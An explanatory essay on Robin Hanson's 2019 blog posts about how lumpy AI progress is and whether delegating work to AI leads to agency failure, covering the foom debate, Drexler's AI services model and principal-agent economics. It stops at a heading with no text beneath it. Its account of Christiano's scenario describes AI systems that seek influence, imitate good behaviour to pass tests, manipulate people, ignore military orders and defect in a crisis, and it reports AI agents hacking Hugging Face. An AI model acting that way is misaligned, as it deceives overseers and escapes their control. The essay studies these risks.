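# Robin Hanson's 2019 posts on lumpy AI progress and agency failure

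## What debate did Hanson's 2019 posts join?

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who helped pioneer prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he applies economics to subjects most economists leave alone, including the future of artificial intelligence.

In 2019 Hanson published two blog posts on whether advanced AI could take control of the world from humans. *How Lumpy AI Services?* responds to Eric Drexler, an engineer who had pictured advanced AI as a large set of separate services. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published eight weeks later, responds to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who feared that people would lose control of society by handing more and more of its work to machines. Both posts continue an argument that Hanson had begun in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then writing for the same blog.

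### The foom debate of 2008

Yudkowsky, a researcher at the nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected that an AI able to improve its own design would at some point do so explosively. He and Hanson used the word "foom" for one small AI system improving itself so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts they wrote against each other and the transcript of a live debate they held in June 2011 at Jane Street, a trading firm. In the live debate, Yudkowsky described his scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small programming team adds some deep insights of its own to the published research and builds, in its basement, an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The AI makes itself better at programming AI, then uses that added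 skill to improve itself again.

Yudkowsky's argument depended on that loop. He compared two ways of holding a bond. An investor who spends the interest collects a total of y = m·t after time t, which grows linearly. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest has a holding that grows in proportion to its size, dy/dt = m·y, and so grows exponentially, as e^(mt). Human technology has grown roughly exponentially while human brains have stayed much the same for thousands of years. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd for that curve to keep its shape if the technology began to do the research. He did not commit to an equation, but he expected such a loop either to fizzle out, because each improvement led to too few others, or to explode. A steady climb in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

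Hanson found this unpersuasive. He argued that equations for any two things that speed each other up will give infinite growth if they leave out diminishing returns and everything else. Real economies contain dozens of such loops, and together they usually produce exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. For a foom, the AI's loop would have to be much stronger than everything that slows it down, and neither man had a measurement of how strong it would be.

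Yudkowsky held that changes to whatever does the innovating, such as the arrival of human brains, matter far more than the inventions it produces. Hanson tested this against history. If Yudkowsky was right, growth should have sped up much more when humans appeared than when farming or industry did, but as far as Hanson could tell, the three jumps were of similar size. Yudkowsky answered that he cared about how fast knowledge improves, and that counts of people or grain are a poor guide to it. This answer rescues his view from Hanson's test but makes it harder to test in general.

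Hanson's favorite illustration was an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help to improve other tools, and now and then a set of tools can rapidly improve one another. UberTool plans to find such a set, spend millions on improving it this way, and keep the results to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance.

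The nearest thing to a real UberTool that Hanson knew of was the team of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand professionals a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson explained this by arguing that a few key insights rarely make a tool effective without thousands of small ones, which a large community of builders and users accumulates over time. Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's tools did little to improve the minds that designed them, whereas a self-rewriting AI would improve its own. One team with 1960s computers is weak evidence about such an AI, but it does count against the idea that a head start on mutually improving tools is enough by itself.

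The audience at the Jane Street debate could vote on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would come to dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming and industry did. Hanson said they would not. Edinburgh gained something from its early start in the Industrial Revolution, but it needed a larger economy around it, and other places could copy what it did. Farming spread about half through farmers who took new land and half through neighbors who copied them and interbred with them. The first humans displaced nearly all their rivals, which Hanson attributed to how little separate species can share innovations. On his reading of the economic growth literature, the vast majority of innovation since then has been small and incremental and has come from many industries and places, and most of the world has gained from even the largest advances.

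Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how fast a foom had to be. In December 2008 Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI could grow in about a week from being unimportant to being able to take over the world, which Hanson guessed meant growing by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of growth up to a critical point and much faster growth after it. The next day he added that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson objected that if the AI was visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret that long. By then they disagreed less about speed than about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson never put the chance of that at zero, and in 2011 he told an audience that somebody ought to be working on it.

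### New worries by 2019

A decade later many more people worried about AI, but Hanson thought almost none of them had taken an interest in his critique. He kept hearing from people who were now less worried about foom but had new worries they considered just as serious. His impression came from conversations rather than a survey, but Christiano fits it well. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) began by setting aside the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise, and said that failure would probably look different.

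The change puzzled Hanson because foom had been the reason to hurry. If a takeover can come suddenly, at an unknown date, and nobody can do much once it has started, all the useful work has to happen beforehand. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he said that people had moved away from that scenario but that he had not heard as many other reasons for starting early.

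The exchange that followed lasted little more than a year. In January 2019, Drexler set out Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), his model of advanced AI as many bounded services, including one that develops new services, in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Hanson posted about it on 14 February. Christiano's post appeared on the forum LessWrong on 17 March. Hanson answered on 10 April, according to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. Hanania counts both 2019 posts among Hanson's main pieces on AI alignment.

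On 22 May Stuart Armstrong, another researcher at the Oxford institute, replied to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, citing child kings whose own advisers had deposed them. AI Impacts interviewed Hanson on 5 September and published the transcript on 13 November. In February 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson published *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* after consulting Hanson, Christiano and economists who study delegation.

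### Lumps, agents and rents

Hanson uses "lumpiness" to mean the extent to which a total comes in a few large pieces rather than many small ones. His February post depends on distinguishing two kinds of lumpiness.

Innovation lumpiness is how much of a field's progress comes from a few large advances. Locomotive progress was not very lumpy. Hanson described to AI Impacts a record of the best locomotive at each date from about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up only a small part of the total gain. Progress in treating diabetes was very lumpy. Doctors first gave insulin to a patient in 1922, and it soon turned a fatal childhood disease into one people could live with.

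Task lumpiness is the extent to which useful work requires one wide-ranging system because splitting the work up would be inefficient. A restaurant's work is not very lumpy, since it can buy its bread from a baker and send its tablecloths to a laundry at no loss. Writing a novel is lumpier because ten novelists who write three chapters each are unlikely to produce a good one.

Innovation can be lumpy without tasks being lumpy, and vice versa. AI could advance in small steps and still end up as one system that does everything, or a single large discovery could improve many separate services. Hanson's case against foom had been about innovation, and he wrote about Drexler's report because he saw in it a similar argument about tasks.

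The April post takes its vocabulary from the economics of delegation, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. When a car owner hires a mechanic, for instance, the owner is the principal and the mechanic is the agent. The owner has to pay for the mechanic's time and parts even if the mechanic is honest, but cannot see everything the mechanic knows and does. Suppose the mechanic would have done the repair for $200 but gets $300 because the owner does not know how easy it was. The extra $100 is an agency rent, which is what an agent's hidden knowledge or actions let it earn above the least it would have accepted.

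Agency failure is the value a principal loses because the agent does not do exactly what the principal wants. It can occur even when the agent earns no rent. Suppose a mechanic works hard for the bare $200 but tunes the engine for speed when the owner wanted to save fuel. The mechanic earns nothing extra, but the owner gets less than a perfect agent would have delivered.

### Where Hanson puts the burden of argument

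In both posts, Hanson argues as he did in the foom debate. He places the feared event in a wider class of cases that scholars have already studied at length, reports what they usually find, and asks anyone who expects AI to be different to show why.

Hanson had argued against Yudkowsky by placing AI in the wider class of economic growth. *How Lumpy AI Services?* uses the size of firms instead. Drexler's critics expected one unified AI to outperform a collection of services, and Hanson compared them to Marx and Engels, who predicted that capitalism would end in a few giant monopolies. He wrote that most scholars today do not think unregulated firms would grow so huge. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* uses agency relations as the wider class. Hanson counted 234,000 papers on them in Google Scholar and knew of none that supported an apocalypse. He conceded that the relation between people and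 AI might be special, but said that those who claim it is should bear the burden of argument.

Starting from a record of similar cases is sensible, because there are few facts about a machine that nobody has built, and the record makes it harder for a good story to pass as evidence. The difficulty is deciding which cases are similar. Hanson and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about this in 2008, when Yudkowsky wanted to compare advanced AI with the origin of life and the origin of the human mind, and Hanson asked why anyone should accept that comparison. Yudkowsky objected that past growth trends came from a world without the feedback loop he was talking about, so extending them left out the point at issue. Hanson granted that one can describe a new thing as unprecedented or as another example of something familiar, and said that the question is which description makes the most sense.

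How far the economics literature shifts the burden of proof depends on which cases economists have studied, not on its size of 234,000 papers. Their findings put the burden where Hanson wants it if many of those cases share the feature people fear in AI, but do little to shift it if most of them lack that feature.

Hanson also argued that anyone who wants large efforts now must justify the timing. At the end of the April post, he wrote that even if agency problems with AI turned out to be unusually severe, that would not justify trying to solve them so far ahead of knowing the details. He compared this to worrying about cars, television or nuclear weapons in the year 1000, which would have been much too early. The comparison works only if powerful AI is a long way off. Hanson believed it was, and said in the interview with AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably a century away or more.

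## Will powerful AI come in a few large pieces?

Hanson thought powerful AI was far off partly because he expected progress to come in many small pieces. He found a related claim, about the finished technology, in Drexler's report.

### Drexler's services

Drexler began with how people build AI. They design, train and test systems, and AI can take over more and more of these tasks. AI research would then keep speeding up, much as Yudkowsky expected, but through many tools in many places rather than through one program rewriting itself. Over time the world would gain AI services for nearly every task people do, including developing new services, and autonomous agents would be one product among many.

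Machine translation is Drexler's example of a safe service. A translation system could contain more knowledge about languages and the world than any human translator and still have no goal beyond translating the next piece of text. Drexler also treated providing a service and developing one as separate tasks, so a system that translates does not have to build better translation systems. He thought AI could still be dangerous, because services could help bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent. He also saw no clear line between a safe service and such an agent.

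In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson read the dispute between Drexler and his critics as an argument about task lumpiness, or how wide a range of tasks a service must cover to work well. If each service has a narrow enough task, there is little risk that it will take over the world to complete it. He noted that both sides thought people could monitor what passes between services more easily than what happens inside them, but they disagreed about how large the most efficient services would be. A service that has to cover a very wide range of tasks would be harder to monitor and could do more harm if it had the wrong values.

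### The comparison with firms

People who fear giant monopolies, as Marx and Engels did, have several reasons, including market power, collusion and the corruption of governments. Hanson picked out the reason that matches the worry about AI, which is that larger producers may be more efficient.

Economists study this question under the label "make versus buy". A firm that makes something itself grows larger than it would if it bought the thing. Making tends to be better when the thing has to fit closely with the firm's central decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract for it. A phone company may design its own chips because the chip and the phone have to change together, but it has little reason to make its own cardboard boxes. Hanson wrote that smaller firms tend to be more efficient when there are no reasons of this kind.

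He added that anyone who fears giant AI firms should first want to remove the policies that make technology firms large. He listed four:

- incentives to form patent pools, in which firms share their patents with one another
- regulations with fixed compliance costs, which weigh more on a small firm than on a large one
- taxes and rules that apply to exchanges between firms but not within them
- the lack of common-carrier rules in new network industries, which would make a network serve all customers on the same terms

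This advice is awkward for people who want strict safety rules for AI developers, since such rules usually have fixed costs too.

However, the history of firm sizes provides little evidence about how wide-ranging AI systems will be. "Make versus buy" explains where one firm ends and another begins, but a company can rent a single AI system to thousands of small firms, so an economy without giant firms could still depend on one very wide-ranging system. The system's range depends on whether training it for many tasks costs less than training a separate system for each.

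### Three critics and Hanson's answer

Peter McCluskey worried about the delay caused by keeping people in charge of the pieces. In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), on the blog Bayesian Investor, he considered an AI told to cure cancer. Left to itself, it might choose a "cure" that few people want, such as freezing the patients. Drexler wanted people to split the goal into narrower ones, with help from AI, and check that each was compatible with human welfare. McCluskey guessed that the checks would delay a cure by somewhere between hours and months. He thought most people would accept that, but the example was close enough to a real temptation to unsettle him. He also wrote that if developers have to give their systems broad goals to compete, it's a sign that something is wrong with Drexler's model. McCluskey was about 50% confident that services and ordinary vigilance would be enough to avoid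 a global catastrophe.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Hanson quotes, pointed out that end-to-end learning had beaten more structured approaches in computer vision and language, and that robotics seemed to be going the same way. In end-to-end learning, developers train one system to go from raw input to final output without designing the stages in between. Shah expected services to come first, because structured systems need less computing power, but he also expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. Drexler argued in his report's chapter on end-to-end learning that it produces powerful systems of bounded scope, and that developers do best to build broad abilities by combining focused ones.

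In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), on the blog Thinking Complete, Richard Ngo argued that powerful services are hard to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. He gave the example of writing the post itself, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing. He could not see how to divide that work between one service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. Even where tasks can be divided, he thought it would be more efficient to put the necessary mental faculties in one system, because people use most of the same ones for most tasks.

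Hanson answered that the critics were ignoring what people had learned from software and business. He wrote that beginners greatly overestimate how easy it is to build large software systems without much structure, just as many people overestimated how easy it would be to build huge firms. He granted that machine learning systems had less visible structure than the programs they replaced. But even the best had a lot of structure, and he expected systems of much wider scope to need a lot more.

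This is a good answer to anyone who expects a vast AI without internal parts, but Ngo said, in a passage that Hanson left out of his quotation, that he was not arguing against modular AI. He objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does, because he expected systems that learn their own structure to win. An AI could have all the structure Hanson predicted and still be one large system whose workings nobody can understand.

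### The size of advances

Wide-ranging systems would be less alarming if many competing teams had them at about the same time. Whether that happens depends on how lumpy innovation is, the subject of Hanson's older argument.

In a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposed using citations, a rough measure of a paper's importance, to test whether AI research is unusually lumpy. After dividing each paper's citation count by the average for its field and year, most fields show almost the same distribution, with many rarely cited papers and a few very popular ones. Hanson reasoned that if AI research was lumpier than other fields, its citations should be more concentrated in a few papers, and he expected that they were not. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that even the most cited papers account for a relatively small share of all citations.

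The curve hardly varies between fields, which is a problem for this test. Researchers might cite papers according to their rank within a field, in which case a field with enormous breakthroughs and one with tiny improvements would produce the same curve. Hanson raised this possibility and thought it unlikely. Until someone rules it out, citations can't show how lumpy AI is compared with other fields. His record of the best locomotives is better evidence because it measures performance directly, but it covers only locomotives.

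Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that discarded human knowledge of the board game Go and played better as a result. Hanson replied that one big advance, like one large earthquake, should not much change estimates of the usual size, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He later cited an analysis in which progress at Go looked unusual when plotted against time but normal when plotted against computing power. That supports his view only if computing power itself grows smoothly, because a company that suddenly spends a hundred times as much on computing can still leap ahead.

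These examples reflected Hanson's view that a mind is smart because it has a great many tools, most of them useful for only some tasks. He compared the brain to a program with 100,000 lines of code, of which 100 run most of the time and the rest handle rare situations. He doubted that any easy learning algorithm could find all the others. He said someone could change his mind by showing that a better overall design makes a system ten or a hundred times better. He suspected the improvement was more like 10%.

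Two of Hanson's readers saw other ways for small advances to have large effects. One pointed to the first nuclear bomb, which needed many improvements that produced no explosion until together they produced one of 22 kilotons. Another, also on Overcoming Bias, made Yudkowsky's point that AI progress can speed up further AI progress. The bomb example is a problem for Hanson even without such feedback, because it shows that smooth innovation can have sudden results.

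### How lumpiness affects the date

Hanson estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. He based this on asking AI researchers how far their own specialties had progressed over about twenty years, which he trusted more than surveys in which researchers typically expected it in 40 or 50 years. In surveys, researchers put the date when most people would lose their jobs about twice as far away as the date when computers could do almost everything. Hanson thought the two dates should be close.

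If AI progress is lumpy, AI could arrive as early as next year even if the average wait is long. Suppose AI depends on a single discovery that is equally likely to come in any year, with an average wait of 200 years. The chance is then 0.5% a year, or about 10% over twenty years and 39% over a century. Hanson agreed that someone who believed this should start preparing at once.

Now suppose AI needs 100 steps, one after another, each with an independent random wait that averages two years. The average total is still 200 years, but short and long waits mostly cancel out. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, equals the average for a single wait of this kind, so for n steps with an average total of T years, the standard deviation of the total is T/√n. With 100 steps it is 20 years, or 10% of the average, which fits Hanson's remark that AI would take "10% less or 10% more" than expected.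 The chance of finishing all the steps within a century is below one in a billion.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that people know the average. Suppose the 100 steps are equally likely to take about 50 years or about 350. The average is still 200 years, but the chance of finishing within 60 years is almost one half. The calculation also assumes a steady pace. If AI makes research ten times faster once half the steps are done, the second hundred years shrink to ten. Hanson said that past experience is a good guide only while the tools, people and incentives stay similar. Smooth progress therefore makes an early surprise unlikely only for someone who knows roughly how much work remains and how fast it will go.

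### The case for waiting

Hanson's advice to wait followed from his timeline. People will know more about AI later, and resources they save now will be available then. Engineers usually learn from small, frequent failures, such as car crashes, or study a particular design, such as one for a nuclear plant, to find what could break. He doubted that AI would bring many problems that people must coordinate on before seeing any sign of them.

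His interviewers suggested that even if AI is far off, researchers could start building a field of AI safety now. The field would gain people and knowledge over time, and the problems it studies now may overlap with later ones. Hanson returned to his year-1000 comparison, replying that nobody then should have founded a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction, because it makes sense to build a field only shortly before people need it.

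That answer depends on knowing when the need will come. If a field takes twenty years to build, the single-discovery example gives a 10% chance that AI arrives before the field is ready. Hanson did want some people, perhaps a hundred, to keep thinking about the dangers and asking whether it was time to do more. He objected more to how much attention people who care about the future gave to AI. He also feared that too many early warnings would leave the public skeptical when the danger was real.

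He later restated these views. In 2022 he wrote that many fears about AI are really fears about large long-term changes of any kind. In 2023, as quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), he expected the economy to start growing much faster sometime in the next few centuries, probably because of AI. He thought this transition would take about a decade, which would give ordinary testing time to catch problems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objected that he had no rule for deciding when past growth trends apply to a new danger. Hanson replied that his critic had offered no other basis for estimating how fast things would go.

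### The evidence since 2019

Measured progress in AI has been fast, and much of it has been fairly smooth. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human professional would need. Ryan Greenblatt reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that this length had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically, without any very large jumps. According to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours by July 2026. A broader index of 40 benchmarks rose steadily from 2022 to 2024 and two to three times faster after that.

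These trends support Hanson on the size of advances, but they also support his reader's point about the bomb. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop", and two months later he wrote that they were transforming his profession. Wiblin attributes the change to agents making fewer errors on each step of a long job. An agent that gets each step of a 100-step job right 99% of the time finishes the job without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time. A modest improvement can therefore turn a tool that people mostly avoid into one they rely on.

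On task lumpiness, Shah and Ngo's views have held up better than Hanson's. The leading models are general-purpose systems, and one model can write software, prove theorems and draft policy papers. Developers got there largely by giving similar learning methods more data and computing power, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's doubt that an easy learning algorithm could find most of the tools a mind needs. Supply is also concentrated in a few companies, partly because research and training have enormous fixed costs. Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic alone to be earning at a rate of more than $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. But no company has a monopoly, and rivals are only months behind the leaders, so Hanson's prediction that no single project would get far ahead has held so far.

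People still often use these systems in the way Drexler's model describes, by giving a general model a limited task or dividing a large job among many agents. As Drexler warned, this does not make the systems safe. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the notes to Wiblin's podcast episode.

Hanson's timeline has held up worst. In 2019 he said that AI was not close and that experienced researchers agreed. By November 2026, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, described a mathematics profession in crisis after AI solved a series of open problems, including the famous Navier-Stokes problem about fluid flow. Hanson had also suggested asking how often insiders who see radical potential in their own field turn out to be right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped*, compared forecasts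 with 18 months of progress and found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. AI experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated it most.

After the interview, Hanson named two signposts for judging how close general AI is. One is the share of world income spent on computer hardware and software. Wiblin puts investment in AI, which is only part of that spending, at perhaps $600 billion in 2026, or about 0.5% of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. This is a small share of world income but an extraordinary sum for one technology. Hanson had said that unusually high spending on AI research would make earlier AI booms a less relevant guide.

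The other signpost is the share of useful tasks that computers do. In 2019 Hanson had been studying ratings of how automated about 800 kinds of American jobs were, and had found that what made a job easy to automate had changed little in twenty years. Nobody has a good estimate of the share for 2026. Jason Furman once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had a staff of about 35, and in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) he says he thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of its work. His estimate is a judgment, not the result of a trial, and it concerns desk work. Even in software, METR's rule of thumb is that a model never succeeds at about a third of the tasks at the limit of its ability.

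The tasks that AI cannot do may hold back the rest. Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, compares the economy to a chain only as strong as its weakest link, and expects slow human work to delay the effects of fast machines, possibly for decades. Forecasts about AI research differ on a similar question. In Bodkin's model (2026, *AI Takeoff*), AI outperforms the top experts in June 2027 if it quickly learns to judge the real value of research, and in February 2029 if it learns this slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Others, including Naam (2026) in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, remain unconvinced.

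Hanson told AI Impacts that he had no objection to safety work on existing techniques if they were likely to produce broad human-level AI within twenty years. If forecasts like Bodkin's are even roughly right, AI was less than ten years away when he said this.

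## Did Christiano's scenario imply ruinous losses from delegation?

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagined a world where many AI systems already do useful work across the economy and people lose control anyway. This scenario requires neither a sudden leap in AI nor one project far ahead of the rest. He thought it would be the main danger if researchers failed to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want.

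### Two ways to lose control

The first part of the scenario depends on some goals being easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because there is no quick test of whether the help was any good. Similarly, police can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes they have prevented. Machine learning works by trying huge numbers of strategies and keeping those that score well, so Christiano expected it to help most with measurable goals.

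People would therefore give AI systems proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Profit, for example, is a proxy for what a company does for its customers. Christiano expected pursuing these proxies to serve the real goals at first but not later. Companies would profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a time, people would notice these problems and correct the proxies. Eventually the system would become too complex for people to understand, and they would have to leave the corrections to AI systems that were themselves pursuing proxies. Christiano expected popular movements for reform, but he thought that most would be badly aimed and that any country that slowed down would fall behind the others. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people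 really would be getting richer "for a while".

The second part is about AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out many behaviors and keeps those that score well. Because developers deploy the systems that score well, a system that seeks influence has a reason to do so, and training could favor it as much as a system with the intended goal. Christiano did not know how often this would happen. It could be common, since many different goals make influence useful and few match what the developers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so it might produce one that roughly does the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to score well for other reasons. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

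Such systems would be hard to remove, because any test for good behavior also rewards a convincing imitation of it. Early on, they would gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. A few might fail visibly; for example, an automated company might run off with its money. But if people got good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that frightened them into doing more.

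Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack would make some automated systems fail, and those failures would disturb others. Influence-seeking systems would stop cooperating because they would gain more from holding power after the crisis than from keeping their place in the old order. Christiano called this a correlated automation failure and thought people might be unable to recover from it. He also described a quieter version in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

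### Hanson's reading

Hanson took this as a claim about agency. On his reading, Christiano feared that as AI systems became more capable, the agency rents they took and people's losses from agency failure would grow so much that people would end up "apocalypse level worse off" than before.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson found it simpler and easier to believe that when people do twice as much and get about twice as much value from it, they also lose about twice as much through imperfect agency, and their agents earn about twice as much in rents. If the same holds for AI, people will lose more to more capable systems but also keep more.

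Hanson also mentioned what he called a well-known worry, that AI systems more useful than people might earn more, save their earnings and eventually own most of the world's capital. He set this aside because he did not think it was what Christiano feared, but it turned out to be close.

### Where rents come from

A standard model of hidden effort shows when Hanson's scaling claim holds. *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort 2001) solves the general case, but a numerical example is easier to follow. Suppose a shop owner sends a salesman to a client, and a sale is worth 100 to her. He makes the sale with probability 0.8 if he prepares and 0.4 if he doesn't. Preparing costs him the equivalent of 10 in time and trouble.

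An owner who could watch him prepare would pay him 10 for it and keep 80 − 10 = 70 on average. That is better than the 40 she would get by paying him nothing and letting him skip the preparation. But suppose she sees only whether he made the sale, and he has no money, so she can't fine him when he fails. She has to offer him a commission, w, for success. He will prepare only if

0.8w − 10 ≥ 0.4w,

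which means that w must be at least 25. With a commission of 25 he earns 20 on average. Of this, 10 pays for his effort and the other 10 is rent. The owner keeps 60.

The rent equals what the salesman could get without preparing, which is a 40% chance of earning 25, worth 10. The owner has to make preparing at least that attractive. In general, if effort costs c and raises the chance of success from p_L to p_H, the commission is c/(p_H − p_L) and the rent is p_L·c/(p_H − p_L). Ray (2012), in *Microeconomics 2*, derives the same formula.

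If the value of the sale and the cost of preparing for it both double, the commission rises to 50 and the rent to 20. The owner keeps 120, when she would have kept 140 with perfect monitoring. The rent and the owner's loss have both doubled, as Hanson said.

But the formula doesn't include the value of the sale. If the sale becomes twice as valuable but takes no more effort, the rent stays at 10 and the owner does better than Hanson's rule predicts. She does worse if success becomes a poorer guide to effort. Suppose a salesman who hasn't prepared makes the sale 60% of the time. To get him to prepare, the owner would have to offer a commission of 50, giving him a rent of 30 and leaving her with 40. She does better to pay him nothing and accept the 60 she can expect if he doesn't prepare. Agency failure then leaves her with 10 less than she would get with perfect monitoring, even though he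 earns no rent.

The owner can lose only so much, because she can always give up on effort in this way. That gives Hanson some support, since nothing like an apocalypse can happen in the model, but only because the worst thing the salesman can do is nothing.

Better monitoring reduces the rent, and Ray shows that even an unreliable sign of effort helps. In the example with the original numbers, the owner could also survey the client. Whether or not there is a sale, the client praises the salesman 80% of the time if he prepared and 40% of the time if he didn't. If the owner pays only when she gets both a sale and praise, the rent falls from 10 to about 3.3. For AI, Hanson's scaling claim therefore depends on whether people get better at checking the work as fast as the work gets harder to check.

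Carlier and Davidson, who studied what the economics of delegation implies for AI risk, first wrote that agents "will" get some rents when their interests differ from the principal's and monitoring is imperfect. Wei Dai, who often writes about AI safety, asked why, since competing agents should bid against one another until no rent was left. Dai had also found a model in which effort is hidden but agents get no rent. Carlier and Davidson changed "will" to "could".

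In the example, the salesman earns a rent because he has no money. The owner would refuse a rival who offered to work for a commission of 20, because at that rate the rival would gain more by not preparing. If the salesman can pay her 10 in advance, he earns no rent. He pays the 10, spends another 10 on effort and earns 20 on average, so he breaks even and the owner gets her 70. If he has only 6 to pay, he keeps a rent of 4. Laffont and Martimort also describe a more extreme arrangement, in which the salesman here would buy the whole opportunity from her for 70 and keep the 100 if he made the sale.

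All of this assumes that the salesman cares only about his average income. If he dislikes risk, he will want extra pay for taking it, so the owner will lose something even when the salesman earns no rent.

An AI system that owns nothing can therefore earn a rent, but once it has saved enough, its employer can ask for a deposit instead of paying the rent. How rich AI systems could get from rents would depend partly on whether people knew what the systems owned and could make them put it at stake.

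### Christiano's reply

Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario implied extremely high agency rents, and he said it did not. He was concerned that ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively rich. As he put it, humans have been the only superpower until now, and AI would give them a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless the two countries come into conflict. AI would probably make people richer too, but they would have a smaller share of influence over the future. They could also lose in absolute terms if they later had to fight AI systems or compete with them for scarce resources.

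Suppose people own everything in an economy worth 100. AI then raises its value to 1,000, of which AI systems own 800. People are now twice as rich, but their share has fallen to a fifth. Carlier and Davidson weren't sure why people should care about their share rather than their total influence. They suggested that resources are finite, so when one party gains influence, another loses it.

The worst harm would therefore come after the delegated work was done. Carlier and Davidson gave the example of an agent who uses her earnings to buy a gun and later shoots her employer. Economists would not count this harm as an agency rent, even though it is very bad for the employer, because their models measure how much an agent can earn and leave out what she does with the money.

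Christiano's reply removes the conflict with Hanson's scaling claim, but it doesn't explain how ordinary rents could give AI systems most of the world's wealth. In the salesman example, the owner gains 60 and the agent gains 10. If both save the same fraction of their gains, agents will own only a seventh of the new wealth. If owners save only 6 of their 60 and agents save all 10, agents will own more than 60% of the new wealth. So a large loss of influence requires something beyond ordinary rents, such as AI systems saving more than people do or investing better.

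Hanson and Christiano agreed that AI systems would need rents to get rich. The systems would also have to be allowed to keep what they earned. Hanson compared them to slaves, whose owners took most of their earnings above subsistence, and he expected that most of the wealth AI created could go to its owners in the same way.

### Was Hanson's reading fair?

Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading was reasonable. In a footnote, they wrote that Christiano's original post had not made clear that people would be better off in absolute terms, at least in the first part of the scenario, where there is no conflict. Christiano had written that the proxies would "come apart" and that people would get richer "for a while", which suggests that things get worse later. He had also compared the early stages of the scenario to principal-agent problems in human institutions, so it is not surprising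 that Hanson, an economist, treated the scenario as one.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, seems to have read the first part the same way. He pointed out that people have increasingly used proxies and optimized for them since the Industrial Revolution, yet life has kept getting better. This is good evidence against the idea that chasing measurable targets usually does more harm than good, but weaker evidence against Christiano, who also expected a period of improvement. In his scenario, the trouble begins when people no longer understand the system well enough to correct its proxies, and for the past two centuries they have been able to correct them, though often slowly.

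Hanson told AI Impacts that he was "baffled" by the clarification, because he had thought agency was the whole point of the post. He now understood Christiano to be worried about wealth redistribution. Hanson said that any large social change can redistribute wealth, and he did not see why AI would do so more than other changes, or more suddenly, or in a way that called for earlier action.

That is a fair question about the first part of the scenario, but "wealth redistribution" is a poor description of the second. When a new industry makes its founders rich, wealth moves between people who all still need food, laws and a habitable planet. Christiano's influence-seeking systems might need none of these, and he expected that people would be unable to get rid of them after a catastrophe. If he was right, people would have to act before such systems were widely deployed, but not necessarily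 decades before, so this only partly answers Hanson's point about timing.

### Gradual disempowerment

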